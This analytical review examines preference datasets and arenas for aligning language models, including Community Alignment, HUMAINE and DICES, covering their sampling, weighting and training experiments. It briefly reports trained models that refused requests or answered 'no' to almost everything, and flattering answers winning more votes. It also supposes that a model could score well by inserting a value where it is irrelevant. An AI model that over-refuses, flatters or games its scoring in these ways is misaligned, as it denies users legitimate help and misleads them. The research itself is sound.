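After training, GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of the original model. A win rate of 50% means no shift towards the value. These are the results for DPO:

| Value taught | Llama model | One model, ordinary answers | PRISM's 21 models | One model, negatively correlated answers |
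|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 8B | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Secular-rational | 70B | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Traditional | 8B | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Traditional | 70B | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Self-expression | 8B | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Self-expression | 70B | 59% | 62% | 87% |
| Survival | 8B | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Survival | 70B | 58% | 60% | 85% |

Zhang and colleagues summarise the fine-tuning methods as improving from near chance to around 70–90%. Most of the results for traditional, self-expression and survival values fit this summary, but those for secular-rational values reached only 55–70%. The original models already lean towards secular-rational values, which may leave less room for improvement. However, they also lean towards self-expression values, and the results there still improved a great deal.

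The negatively correlated answers gave the best result in 31 of the 32 combinations of four methods, two models and four values. The exception was prompt steering of the smaller model towards survival values. The win rate there was 43% with the negatively correlated answers and 49% with PRISM's, so neither set of examples moved the model in the right direction.

Models probably learn so little from ordinary answers because the judge has almost nothing to choose between. If none of the four answers to a question about work expresses traditional values, the judge sees ties and the label is partly random. DPO then trains the model on whatever accidental difference separates the chosen answer from the rest. Drawing answers from more models barely helps if they all leave out the same values.

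The GRPO comparison is harder to interpret because the researchers often increased the penalty for moving away from the starting model, which limits how much a model can learn. They did this to prevent useless answers: with ordinary answers, models trained towards traditional or survival values tended to refuse requests, and some trained on PRISM's answers replied "no" to almost everything. Where the penalty was the same for ordinary and negatively correlated answers, the negatively correlated ones still gave better results, so the penalty can't explain the whole difference.

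### A judge in place of people

GPT-4o supplied the labels, provided the rewards during GRPO training and scored the results. The experiment used none of the PRISM participants' choices. In a check on 120 hand-labelled pairs, GPT-4o's accuracy was 85.8% for the traditional and secular-rational dimension and 78.3% for the other dimension. A pair counted as half correct when only one of the two labels was a tie.

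The researchers defend this design by arguing that the experiment tests the candidate answers, not the judge. If GPT-4o uses a slightly odd interpretation of survival values, it uses the same one to label the data and to score the trained models. A training method should be able to learn that interpretation from good data, so the failure with ordinary answers shows that the data didn't contain it.

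This is a good defence of the negative result. GPT-4o applied one value to thousands of prompts, so its choices should be easier to learn from than those of real people, who care about many things and sometimes get distracted. If training methods can't learn that value from GPT-4o's choices between PRISM's answers, they are unlikely to learn it from human votes on the same answers.

The positive result needs stronger evidence. A religious person might still choose a secular answer to a tax question because it is more accurate, so human choices would reflect values less strongly than the judge's do. The scoring also measures only the value being taught. A model could score well on traditional values by bringing up respect for elders where it is irrelevant, such as in a recipe, even if this annoyed people who hold those values. Human raters would have to judge the trained models to rule this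 out. The researchers call their positive result "comparatively weaker" because they tested only two dimensions.

### The dataset

Community Alignment's 3,603 human annotators made 233,319 comparisons in two rounds, in spring and autumn 2025. They are a separate group from YouGov's survey participants. A data-labelling company paid them $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. About 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

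| Country | Language | Annotators | In the balanced subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Hindi or English | 1,192 | 775 |
| Brazil | Portuguese | 703 | 575 |
| United States | English | 672 | 350 |
| Italy | Italian | 531 | 290 |
| France | French | 505 | 225 |

Annotators began with prompts the researchers had prepared, then had conversations about anything that mattered to them. In each conversation, they chose the best of four answers, wrote the next message and chose again, for two to four rounds. Their instructions were to follow their own opinion and ignore what the company or anyone else might value.

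Llama 3.3 70B generated every answer. In the first round, three answers came from negatively correlated sampling and the fourth was Llama's ordinary answer. In later rounds, all four came from this sampling method. The answers therefore vary more in their values than PRISM's, but they share one model's knowledge, mistakes and writing style.

At least ten people judged the same answers for 2,582 of the prompts, compared with four judgements per pair in MultiPref. An even split in a random sample of ten still has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points. The overlap comes from the prepared prompts, since annotators write their own messages after the first round.

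The prepared prompts leave out many of the subjects people disagree about most. The researchers used Llama to draft them and told it to avoid politics, human rights, hate speech, misinformation, and physical and mental health. Annotators could raise such topics themselves, but usually nobody else judged the resulting answers.

The median annotator completed 26 conversations and 67 comparisons, compared with 6 and 19 in PRISM, which makes it easier to learn one person's preferences. Annotators explained 44% of their choices in writing. Some of these explanations came from a training phase, in which everyone also had to pick the one relevant answer from a set of otherwise off-topic ones. The team removed more than 350 people who failed several checks.

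### Who the annotators represent

The researchers wanted annotators who resembled the users of generative AI in each country, but the labelling company could not deliver that mix. In India, 69% of annotators were men. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call. After a second round of recruitment, the researchers used an algorithm to select a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

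Most of these groups are within 5 percentage points of their targets, and the over-55s in France and Italy are within 10. But the targets for age and gender describe AI users, not the whole population. Two-thirds of the balanced Indian subset is under 35, so it is not a census-matched sample of Indian adults.

The researchers couldn't balance the annotators by education. About three-quarters of those in the American subset, and a similar share in the Indian one, have completed a degree or other post-secondary course. All annotators needed some English, because they had to read the instructions and explain their choices in it. The dataset therefore has no judgements from people who speak only Hindi or only Portuguese, though it contains many judgements in those languages.

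### The claim to be first

Zhang and colleagues wrongly call Community Alignment the first preference dataset, apart from the safety dataset DICES, in which several annotators judge the same prompts. OpenAssistant did this in 2023 and HelpSteer2 in 2024, and *Feedback Forensics* (2025) used MultiPref's combined expert and non-expert votes before the February 2026 version of the Community Alignment paper appeared.

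The paper's conclusion claims more narrowly that the dataset is the first to combine this overlap with written explanations, but HelpSteer3 already did so in 2025. HelpSteer3 is also multilingual, although the Community Alignment paper names OpenAssistant as the only other open multilingual preference dataset known to its researchers.

Unlike those datasets, Community Alignment lets researchers both compare ten people's choices on one prompt and look at each person's other choices, age, gender, ethnicity, education and politics.

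### Do contrasting answers exaggerate disagreement?

When answers are written to express different values, people can look more divided than they are. For example, on a scale from 0 (very traditional) to 10 (very secular), half of a group might prefer an answer at 4 and the other half one at 6. If the only candidates are at 1 and 9, and people choose the nearer one, the group splits evenly between two extremes. If there is also an answer at 5, everyone chooses it.

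The same choices could distort training. A model trained on the first half's choices would learn that answers at 1 beat answers at 9, and may move much further towards 1 than anyone wanted. Ordinary answers wouldn't help if they were all at 6, because the model couldn't learn that this half would like something slightly more traditional. A better set would include both moderate and extreme answers, as the YouGov survey did.

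The survey also suggests that many people are content with a model's usual answer. But that answer's popularity is hard to interpret, because people may have liked its clarity or directness more than its values. The researchers had also selected the sets of curated answers partly because the answers in them were clearly distinct. Community Alignment includes an ordinary answer in the first round of every conversation but not in later rounds, so researchers can use only first-round choices to check how often annotators prefer it and on which subjects.

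The contrasts could hide real preferences as well as exaggerate them. If Llama's attempt at a traditional answer is clumsy or stereotyped, people with traditional values may reject it, and the votes would then understate demand for a good traditional answer.

People may also choose an answer without having a settled view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that this is common with complex questions about values. In its experiments on PRISM and PluriHarms, removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Such annotators could also make disagreement in Community Alignment look greater than it is, particularly when they have to choose between four positions they have never considered.

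A deployed model would rarely write some of these answers, but that matters less because the contrast is meant to show which direction people prefer. Developers can decide separately how far to move a model, and Zhang and colleagues say they don't recommend deploying models optimised for one end of either dimension. The unusual answers are a bigger problem for anyone using the dataset to estimate how satisfied people are with existing models.

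### Later work with the data

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that annotators have lasting individual tastes. It looks for features that differ between candidate answers, such as informality, and tests which ones people choose. This separates the preferences that a dataset can measure from those that its annotators express. For Community Alignment, learning how much weight each annotator gives to the more subjective features improved predictions of annotators' choices. Milli also co-led the Community Alignment project, so a similar result from an outside team would be valuable.

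Candidate answers that differ in values can still agree with the user to the same degree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues scored pairs of answers in Community Alignment for agreement with the user and found that most were tied. In the other pairs, annotators preferred the answer that agreed more only about 52% of the time. When users made unsupported claims about themselves, annotators more often preferred the answer that agreed less, by 7.7 percentage points.

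The researchers suggest that the instructions and the mix of annotators made people less inclined to reward agreement. Another possible explanation is that one model wrote all the answers in Community Alignment, so the more agreeable answer can't come from a better model. On Arena, the two answers usually come from different models, and the more agreeable one may also come from the better model.

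The dataset has also become a standard comparison for new work. *MixDPO* (2026) uses it to test a training method that accounts for differences in the strength of people's preferences. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) compare it with their own dataset of about 500,000 artificial preference pairs, which they built from responses to a representative survey of values. They use DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B on each dataset and measure how closely the model's answers match a country's average scores on nine cultural dimensions.

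Training on Community Alignment brought the model moderately closer to the Indian average but not to the Brazilian one, while training on PLURAL brought it closer to both. Indian evaluators who compared answers from the two trained models chose the PLURAL model's as more typical of Indian values 62% of the time. In Brazil the figure was 52%, which shows no clear preference for either model. Agarwal and colleagues argue that Community Alignment mostly records preferences between generic assistant answers and doesn't isolate the cultural values behind those preferences.

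However, their test suits PLURAL better. It favors models that match a national average, and the evaluators judged what was typical of their country rather than what they would like to receive. Zhang and colleagues had found that people's choices on everyday prompts varied widely within each country but hardly at all between countries, so training one model on all of a country's votes would cancel out many of the differences Community Alignment was designed to record.

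## HUMAINE: an arena with a recruited and stratified sample

HUMAINE runs the same kind of anonymous battle as Chatbot Arena, whose voters select themselves, but its organisers recruit the voters and record their age, ethnicity and politics. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) report on 23,404 participants in the United States and Britain who compared 28 models. The project evaluates finished models rather than training them.

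All three researchers work for Prolific, the platform that also supplied the participants for PRISM and MultiPref. Prolific advertises preference data for training AI models in *End-to-end evaluation and training data. Managed for you*, so it stands to gain if developers decide that voters' backgrounds matter. The HUMAINE votes are public, though, and other researchers have reanalysed them.

### One comparison

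The researchers recruited people in 22 groups, or strata:

| Trait | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 18–34, 35–54, 55 and over | 18–34, 35–54, 55 and over |
| Ethnicity | White, African American, Hispanic, Asian | White, Black, Asian, other |
| Politics | Democrat, Republican, independent | Conservative, Labour, Liberal Democrat, Green, Reform UK |

A participant who belonged to several groups could do the task once for each. The task took about 15 minutes and paid £9 an hour. Participants chose any topic from their work, studies, hobbies or daily life, and each message they typed went to two anonymous models at once. They had to continue for at least three turns, and the median conversation had six, compared with an average of 1.3 in Arena's early data. Sending the same message to both models keeps the conversations comparable, but it makes it awkward to answer a question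 that only one model has asked, which may count against models that ask for clarification.

An AI monitor warned people who typed single words or pasted the same message repeatedly, and the researchers removed anyone who received three warnings (less than 1.6% of the sample).

After the conversation, participants chose model A, model B or a tie on five questions. Four covered task performance and reasoning; communication style; how smoothly the model adapted; and trust, ethics and safety. In the fifth, they chose an overall winner. The first four came from a pilot study in which 514 Americans rated models on 30 scales, many of which were positively correlated with each other.

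The 119,890 answers come from about 24,000 comparisons, or barely one per participant. The original data are therefore good for comparing groups but contain little about any one person's lasting preferences.

### From votes to a weighted ranking

The ranking uses an extended version of the Bradley-Terry formula. Each model has a global score for each question, plus a small adjustment for each age, ethnic and political group. For a particular voter, the gap is

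d = (score of A − score of B) + 0.58 × (A's adjustments − B's adjustments)

Each model's adjustment is the sum of its adjustments for that voter's three groups. The factor of 0.58 (1/√3) stops three traits together from counting for more than one would alone. If A scores 0.3 and B scores 0.1, A leads with the average voter. The lead disappears with a voter whose groups give A adjustments totalling −0.35 and B none.

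The formula also allows for ties. Each question has its own tie parameter, v, and the chances of the three outcomes are in the proportions

A wins : tie : B wins = e^d : v : e^(−d)

A larger v means more ties at every gap. With d = 0.2, if v is 0.23, A gets 54% of votes, B gets 36% and 10% are ties. If v is 3.75, A gets 21%, B gets 14% and 65% are ties. In both cases, A wins 60% of the votes that aren't ties.

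Small groups produce noisy results, so the method pulls their adjustments towards zero, the average for that trait. The strength of the pull depends on the trait, so all the age adjustments can be larger if the votes show large, consistent differences between age groups. The method starts by assuming that differences are small, with a typical adjustment moving an even contest only to about 52–48.

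Suppose that adjustments for age are usually around 0.1 in size, and that the votes of two groups both suggest an adjustment of 0.2. If the first group's estimate has a standard error of 0.05, the method shrinks the adjustment to about 0.16. If the second group is much smaller and its estimate has a standard error of 0.2, the method shrinks the adjustment to about 0.04.

The last step is post-stratification, which reweights the groups to match their shares of the population. Here is a made-up panel with too few older people, choosing between models X and Y:

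| Age group | Share of the panel | Share of the population | Choose model X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 55 | 80% | 60% | 55% |
| 55 and over | 20% | 40% | 40% |

In the raw votes, X wins 52% of the time (0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 40). Weighted by population share, X wins 49% (0.6 × 55 + 0.4 × 40), so Y moves ahead. With this weighting, each older person's vote counts as two votes, and each younger person's counts as three-quarters of a vote. HUMAINE instead averages each model's adjustments by population share and adds the result to the model's global score.

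Petrova and colleagues say the weights come from census data, but neither country's census records party support, so the political weights presumably come from another source. The weights don't cover gender or education. Like Prolific's matching for PRISM, they treat each trait separately, so combined groups such as older Republicans may still be out of proportion.

The method also assumes that age has the same effect whatever a person's ethnicity or politics. The researchers checked this assumption for tie rates but not for which models won. Combinations of traits accounted for 7% of the variation in tie rates between American age and political groups, but 50% between British political and ethnic groups. Some of the British groups are very small, with Black supporters of Reform UK making just 26 comparisons, so chance may explain part of the higher figure.

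### Which groups disagreed

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. DeepSeek's V3 came second, and many lower-ranked models were too close to separate.

The researchers measured disagreement by counting how many places each model's rank within a group was from its overall rank. The average shift was 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it fell from second to tenth. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first among older people in both countries.

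The order of the two smaller effects is uncertain. An earlier write-up, Prolific's *HUMAINE*, covered 27 models and found more disagreement between ethnic groups than between political groups. It also concluded that group differences were too small to fundamentally change the top of the ranking.

Recruiting the voters does not seem to have changed the winner either. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the strongest model on average in Arena's votes from April to July 2025 (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*). A difference in the rankings would have been hard to attribute to recruitment, because the conversations differ too. HUMAINE's are longer, and 71.5% of them are requests for information. Coding, a large part of Arena's traffic, isn't among HUMAINE's five most common tasks.

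### How much is due to age?

A small difference in votes can move a model several places. Suppose five neighbouring models win 52%, 51.5%, 51%, 50.5% and 50% of their contests. If the first model's win rate is just over two percentage points lower with older voters, it drops to the bottom of the five. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) gives an extreme example from Chatbot Arena, where removing two carefully chosen votes out of 57,477 changed which model came first.

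Chance also affects the models' ranks. Each of HUMAINE's 22 groups made between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, so an average model appeared in roughly 130 to 190 comparisons per group. A win rate based on that many comparisons has a margin of error of 7 to 9 percentage points. The method's shrinkage reduces this noise, but least for age, the trait with the largest apparent differences. The researchers could divide the participants in half at random and see whether the same models rise and fall with age in both halves.

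The same problem affects independent analysis of the data. Khalaf and colleagues report that HUMAINE's ethnic and political groups often prefer opposite models. Across the 15 models they analysed, one ethnic group cast 14,266 votes and another only 1,392, or about 13 for each of the 105 possible pairs. If two models were equally good, two groups' majorities based on so few votes would disagree by chance about half the time.

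Khalaf and colleagues also calculated a mix of models designed to give the worst-served group the highest possible win rate. On votes held back from the calculation, the mix improved results for the worst-served ethnic groups and modestly reduced them for the best-served ones. This is better evidence that some of the differences are real, although using several models also protects against picking one that was merely lucky.

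Magistral's results suggest that country matters as well as age. American and British over-55s placed it five ranks apart, compared with four for young and old Americans. Later data in Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers 51 models up to June 2026, also show differences by country. DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship rank three to four places higher in the United States than in Britain, while Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models rank higher in Britain.

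Age groups may also rank models differently because they talk about different things. Suppose a model wins 60% of contests about health and 45% of all others, regardless of the voter's age. If health makes up 40% of older people's conversations but only 10% of younger people's, the model wins 51% of contests among older people and 46.5% among younger people. It would rank higher among older people even though both groups have the same tastes. Health was HUMAINE's most common subject (12.9% of conversations), followed by sports, technology and cooking.

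Prolific left a joint analysis of topic and age for later work. It has not released the conversations, but the public data include some information about the tasks, so others could at least compare age groups on similar tasks. Topic may explain only part of the difference, since personal traits poorly predicted what PRISM's participants chose to discuss.

Other studies found less disagreement by age. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), every age, gender and political group produced a ranking close to the overall one, even though individuals often disagreed about particular answers. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which tests models on marketing ideas, found only small rank differences among people aged 25 to 64. The larger shifts came from groups with fewer than 200 judgements each. Age may matter more for open conversation than for these narrower tasks,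 or the differences in HUMAINE may partly reflect its choice of topics and models.

### Who joins a paid panel

Weighting can correct the share of older people in a sample, but not for differences between the older people who join and those who don't. Someone over 55 who does paid online tasks is probably more comfortable with computers than most people of that age, and may want different things from a chatbot.

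In the earlier example, older panel members chose X 40% of the time. Suppose that only a quarter of all older people resemble them, and that the rest would choose X 52% of the time. Older people as a whole would then choose X 49% of the time, and the whole population would choose it about 53% of the time. The unweighted panel gave 52%. Weighting doubled the influence of older panel members, who were not typical of their age group, and so lowered the estimate to 49%, which is less accurate and puts the wrong model ahead.

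Testing this would require a second sample that people can't sign up for, such as one drawn from postal addresses, with help for those who rarely go online. If its older members ranked the models as Prolific's older participants did, there would be less reason to worry.

### What demographics do not explain

In its 2026 update, Prolific writes that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of how people judge. The supporting results concern how participants reach a verdict (for instance, whether their answers to the separate questions all favour the same model) and how much they write in their comments. The figure doesn't measure which model people choose, so it doesn't contradict the shifts in rank.

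Prolific also points out that a trait can affect a ranking even if it barely helps predict one person's vote. A difference of a percentage point or two is undetectable in an individual, but averaged over thousands of people it can reorder models that are almost equal. A developer who learns that a model ranks tenth with older Britons therefore knows very little about what any particular older Briton wants.

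Prolific also could not predict individual choices well from the conversations. Its best predictors picked the winner about 66% of the time, and adding information about the voter's past judgements hardly helped. The remaining third could reflect personal taste that the predictors missed, or choices the same person would make differently on another day. Prolific plans to show people the same comparisons twice to find out.

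### Ties on trust and safety

Participants chose a tie in 10% of their verdicts on the overall winner, but in 65% of those on trust, ethics and safety. Petrova and colleagues say that people can usually tell which model won but find it much harder to say which one they trust. Older people chose a tie on the overall winner more often than those under 35 (12.5% of comparisons, against 9.7%). They may have seen less difference between the models, or been more willing to choose a tie.

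A tie on trust may mean that both models behaved well, that both behaved badly, or that the participant could not tell. The question may also not have applied, for example in a conversation about football or pasta, but the form had no option to say so. The high tie rate is therefore poor evidence that the models are equally safe.

Training on trust judgments requires more data because only 35 of every 100 trust comparisons produce a winner, compared with 90 for the overall question. When two models are close, a developer would need about 2.6 times as many conversations to estimate the gap in trust as precisely as the gap in overall preference.

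Collecting more conversations won't help if the votes that pick a winner on trust reflect some other quality. In Prolific's later data, a single underlying factor accounts for 65% of the variation across the five answers, so people who like a model tend to rate it higher on everything. Suppose that 35 of 100 conversations produce a winner on trust, but only five raised a real safety issue. At least 30 of the 35 labels then reflect something else, such as a friendly tone. A reward model trained on these labels as a measure of safety would mostly learn that other quality.

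Raters also can't reward caution in a conversation that wouldn't lead either model to give dangerous advice. In Movva and colleagues' terms, ordinary conversations seem unable to measure many preferences about safety.

Training on the overall winner may also reward sycophancy. Prolific had an AI model score the conversations for it. In an otherwise even contest, an advantage of one standard deviation in sycophancy raised the chance of winning from 50% to 57%. After adjusting for each model's general strength, the figure was 53%. It probably fell because the models that flattered more also tended to win more. Prolific instead attributes the difference to weak models that happen to flatter, but those would have lowered the unadjusted figure. If the more flattering models won partly because they flattered, the adjustment removes some of the real effect, and 53% is too low.

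Better-calibrated answers, whose confidence more closely fitted the evidence, lost slightly more often than they won. Participants could hardly have checked every claim in a conversation about their health, so they may have found answers that sounded sure more useful. Prolific itself warns developers against using HUMAINE's votes as a training target.

Petrova and colleagues recommend separate tests in which people compare how models handle sensitive subjects, ethical limits and requests for high-stakes advice. Training data also needs separate comparisons of this kind. The prompts have to produce candidate answers that differ in safety, and the form should let people say when safety did not come up.

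## Whether different groups reward different behaviour

HUMAINE's everyday conversations rarely gave people a reason to judge a model's caution. DICES, a safety dataset led by researchers at Google, contains only conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an undesirable reply. Large pools of raters then judged each conversation. Their gender, age and ethnicity are on record, so researchers can test whether groups draw the line between safe and unsafe in different places. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, describe two parts:

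| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 990 | 350 |
| Countries | India and the United States | United States |
| Raters recruited | 173 | 123 |
| Raters removed for poor work | 13 | 19 |
| Ratings per conversation | 60–70 | 104 after removals |
| Safety questions | 24 | 16 |

In DICES-990 each rater judged only some of the conversations, while in DICES-350 every rater judged every conversation. For DICES-350, the researchers aimed for equal numbers in 12 groups, crossing three generations with four ethnicities. They came close on ethnicity, with 21 to 25 Asian, Black, Latino and white raters each, plus 13 multiracial raters. The 12 groups were much less even, and *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) reports only two millennials among the white raters.

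Raters judged the chatbot's last reply in each conversation by answering yes, no or unsure to questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political endorsements and breaches of company policy. A single "yes" made the whole conversation unsafe. By this rule, just over 60% of the ratings in DICES-350 were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

The rule can turn a small difference in strictness into a large difference in ratings. Suppose one rater says "yes" to 1% of questions about harmless conversations and another says "yes" to 2%. If the 16 answers are independent, the first will call 15% of those conversations unsafe and the second 28%.

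DICES contains safety ratings of individual replies rather than comparisons between replies. A rater who objected to a reply may have wanted a refusal, a warning or an explanation, but had no other reply to choose. The dataset therefore shows what groups object to, but gives only indirect evidence of what they would reward.

Google's safety experts also rated DICES-350, and they were far stricter than the other raters. They disagreed with the majority on 34% of conversations. On 30% of all conversations, the expert said unsafe and the majority said safe. Some of the gap comes from majority rule, since a conversation that 45% of raters call unsafe still counts as safe.

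### Which groups disagree

In one DICES conversation, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully says it will be there when they return. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, report that 70% of the 23 Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 white raters. They suggest that the difference comes from the history of racist violence in America. With so few raters, the true gap could be from about 7 to 60 percentage points, and the researchers chose this conversation to illustrate their argument.

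The main analysis uses 101,286 overall ratings from 252 people across both parts of DICES. It estimates how readily each person calls conversations unsafe, how unsafe each conversation generally seems, and what effect a person's traits have. Neither ethnicity nor gender had a clear effect by itself, but some combinations did. The odds that an East Asian woman would call a conversation unsafe were about half those for a white man. If he objected to 12% of conversations, she would object to roughly 6%. South Asian women objected more often than white raters.

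The researchers also report a strong effect of age but contradict themselves about its direction. In one passage they write that older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings, and in another that younger raters found more conversations unsafe. Their results for Indigenous raters, who seemed especially sensitive to severe harm, come from only 10 people.

Prabhakaran and colleagues used DICES-350 to test whether members of a group agree with each other more than they agree with everyone else. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like HelpSteer's kappa, corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. They then divided each group's internal agreement by its agreement with outsiders. A ratio above 1 suggests that the group shares an outlook.

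| Group | People | Agreement within the group | Agreement with outsiders | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latina women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| All Latino raters | 22 | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| All men | 47 | 0.187 | 0.175 | 1.07 |
| All women | 57 | 0.160 | 0.175 | 0.92 |
| All white raters | 25 | 0.145 | 0.159 | 0.91 |
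| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

In six of the ten groups defined by a single trait, members agreed with each other less than with outsiders. Age and gender alone made no significant difference. White men, a group of only nine raters, had the highest ratio of agreement with each other to agreement with outsiders, and theirs was the only ratio that remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. They chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one, compared with less than two to one among raters overall.

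Even the highest agreement in the table is low, so there is little reason to expect two raters from the same group to agree. The researchers caution that alpha may understate agreement when most ratings are the same, and other measures showed more agreement.

Where people live may matter more than these traits do within one country. Prabhakaran and colleagues applied the same method to D3, in which 4,309 people from 21 countries rated how offensive social media comments were. Six of the eight world regions had ratios significantly above 1, the highest being 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa. The participants rated social media comments, so the result may not apply to ratings of chatbot replies.

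### Training models on one group's ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, tested whether such differences affect a trained model. They recruited 1,095 people through Prolific, including 563 in the United States and 525 in Germany. Each person rated five answers, in English or German, to prompts about gender. An uncensored model wrote the answers, sometimes under instructions to reply as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy.

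Participants rated on a five-point scale whether each answer was toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive, stereotyped and helpful. The researchers report differences between groups as percentages, such as men rating answers "18% less toxic", but these are changes in odds. The last column below converts them, assuming that 40% of the comparison group would agree with the description.

| Group and comparison group | Description of the answer | Odds ratio | Share of the group that would agree |
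|---|---|---|---|
| Men, compared with women | Toxic | 0.82 | 35% |
| Men, compared with women | Stereotyped | 0.79 | 35% |
| Conservatives, compared with liberals | Emotionally aware | 1.27 | 46% |
| Conservatives, compared with liberals | Sensitive | 1.28 | 46% |
| Black, compared with white | Emotionally aware | 1.44 | 49% |
| Black, compared with white | Sensitive | 1.58 | 51% |
| Aged 51–60, compared with 18–30 | Helpful | 0.59 | 28% |

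The researchers tested 70 differences, and only these seven were significant. Chance alone would produce three or four. The strongest, such as the one between Black and white participants on sensitivity, are unlikely to be due to chance, but the political differences are less certain. Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five scales.

The researchers then trained separate models with DPO on equal numbers of ratings from each group. They repeated this with seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, all in versions without the usual safety restrictions. GPT-4o-mini scored the results for toxicity from 0 to 1 and labelled emotional awareness as present or absent.

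| Whose ratings the model learned from | Quality measured | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Women instead of men | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals instead of conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White instead of Black participants | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the gap between the women's and men's models, so the choice of raters mattered much less than training against toxicity at all. For emotional awareness, training produced a gain of 0.083, and the gaps of 0.046 and 0.049 are more than half that.

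The cause of these gaps is unclear. DPO learns only which answer in a pair was rated higher, so a group that gives every answer a higher rating doesn't change what the model learns. If liberals rate two answers 3 and 2 and conservatives rate them 4 and 3, both groups produce the same training pair. The gaps must come from something else, such as differences in how the groups ranked answers or in how consistently they did so.

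The gaps could also come from quirks in the ratings. All seven models learned from the same sets of ratings, so their results don't represent seven independent samples of people. The 138 Black participants supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness, and an oddity in those ratings would affect every model. Ali and colleagues could check this by splitting one group at random and training a model on each half. If the two halves produced a gap of 0.04, the difference between Black and white participants' models would be little evidence that the two groups reward different behaviour.

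Finally, GPT-4o-mini judges emotional awareness by a single standard. Black participants might well find the model trained on Black participants' ratings the more emotionally aware of the two. Ali and colleagues had two experts check 50 of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, with 85% agreement, but answering the question would require raters from both groups to judge both models.

### Majority votes and coarse scales

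The same study compared ways of handling disagreement. About three people had rated each answer, and the researchers trained models on five versions of the toxicity ratings:

| Ratings used | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| The average, rounded to the nearest point | −0.229 |
| The most common rating | −0.158 |
| One rating chosen at random | −0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

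Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than using only the most common one, and Ali and colleagues conclude that developers should preserve disagreement as a safety signal. But averaging the ratings worked almost as well as keeping them all, even though averaging also hides who disagreed.

A simpler explanation is that majority voting fails when three people use a five-point scale. If they rate an answer 1, 3 and 4, no rating is the most common, and the researchers' rule picks one of the three at random. The average, 2.67, rounds to a sensible 3. This would explain why majority voting did little better than choosing at random. Requiring unanimity did worst, probably because participants disagreed on 85% of the answers, leaving only around 260 for training.

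The experiment is a good reason not to use majority votes when only a few people rate on a fine-grained scale, but it is much weaker evidence that minority opinions make a model safer.

Toxicity also fell more with a finer scale, by 0.242 with five points, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two. The researchers created the shorter scales by merging answers from the five-point scale, and they dropped neutral answers from the two-point version. Merging creates more ties and leaves fewer usable pairs. The result fits NVIDIA's finding that the strength of a preference is useful in training, but it doesn't show that people asked a yes-or-no question would give worse answers.

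### Predicting one person from a group

As Prolific noted about HUMAINE, groups can differ on average even when membership is a weak predictor of any one member's preferences. Suppose 55% of one group of 1,000 people choose a cautious answer over a blunt one, and 45% of a second group of 1,000 do. The 10-point gap has a margin of error of about 4 points, so it is almost certainly real.

Now suppose that each group mixes two kinds of people. One kind picks the cautious answer 80% of the time and the other only 20% of the time. To produce the averages above, the first kind must make up 58% of the first group and 42% of the second. This is how often a developer could predict a person's next choice:

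| What the developer knows | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| The person's group | 55% |
| One earlier choice | 68% |
| Five earlier choices | 77% |
| Which kind of person it is | 80% |

One earlier choice is a better predictor than the group label, and once the developer has it, the label never changes the prediction. Choosing the cautious answer once multiplies the odds that the person is the cautious kind by four, while belonging to the first group changes those odds by a factor of only 1.4.

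If 40% of women and 35% of men call an answer toxic, the best guess for any one person, woman or man, is that they won't call it toxic. The differences in Ali and colleagues' study are of this size.

The analysis by Homan and colleagues gives some evidence on whether groups differ. A version of their model that included only the identities of the rater and the conversation explained 58.8% of the variation in safety ratings. Adding ethnicity, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised this to 60.4%. Letting the effect of ethnicity vary with the other traits, which produced the paper's main findings, then raised the probability the model assigned to each rating by only about 0.03% on average.

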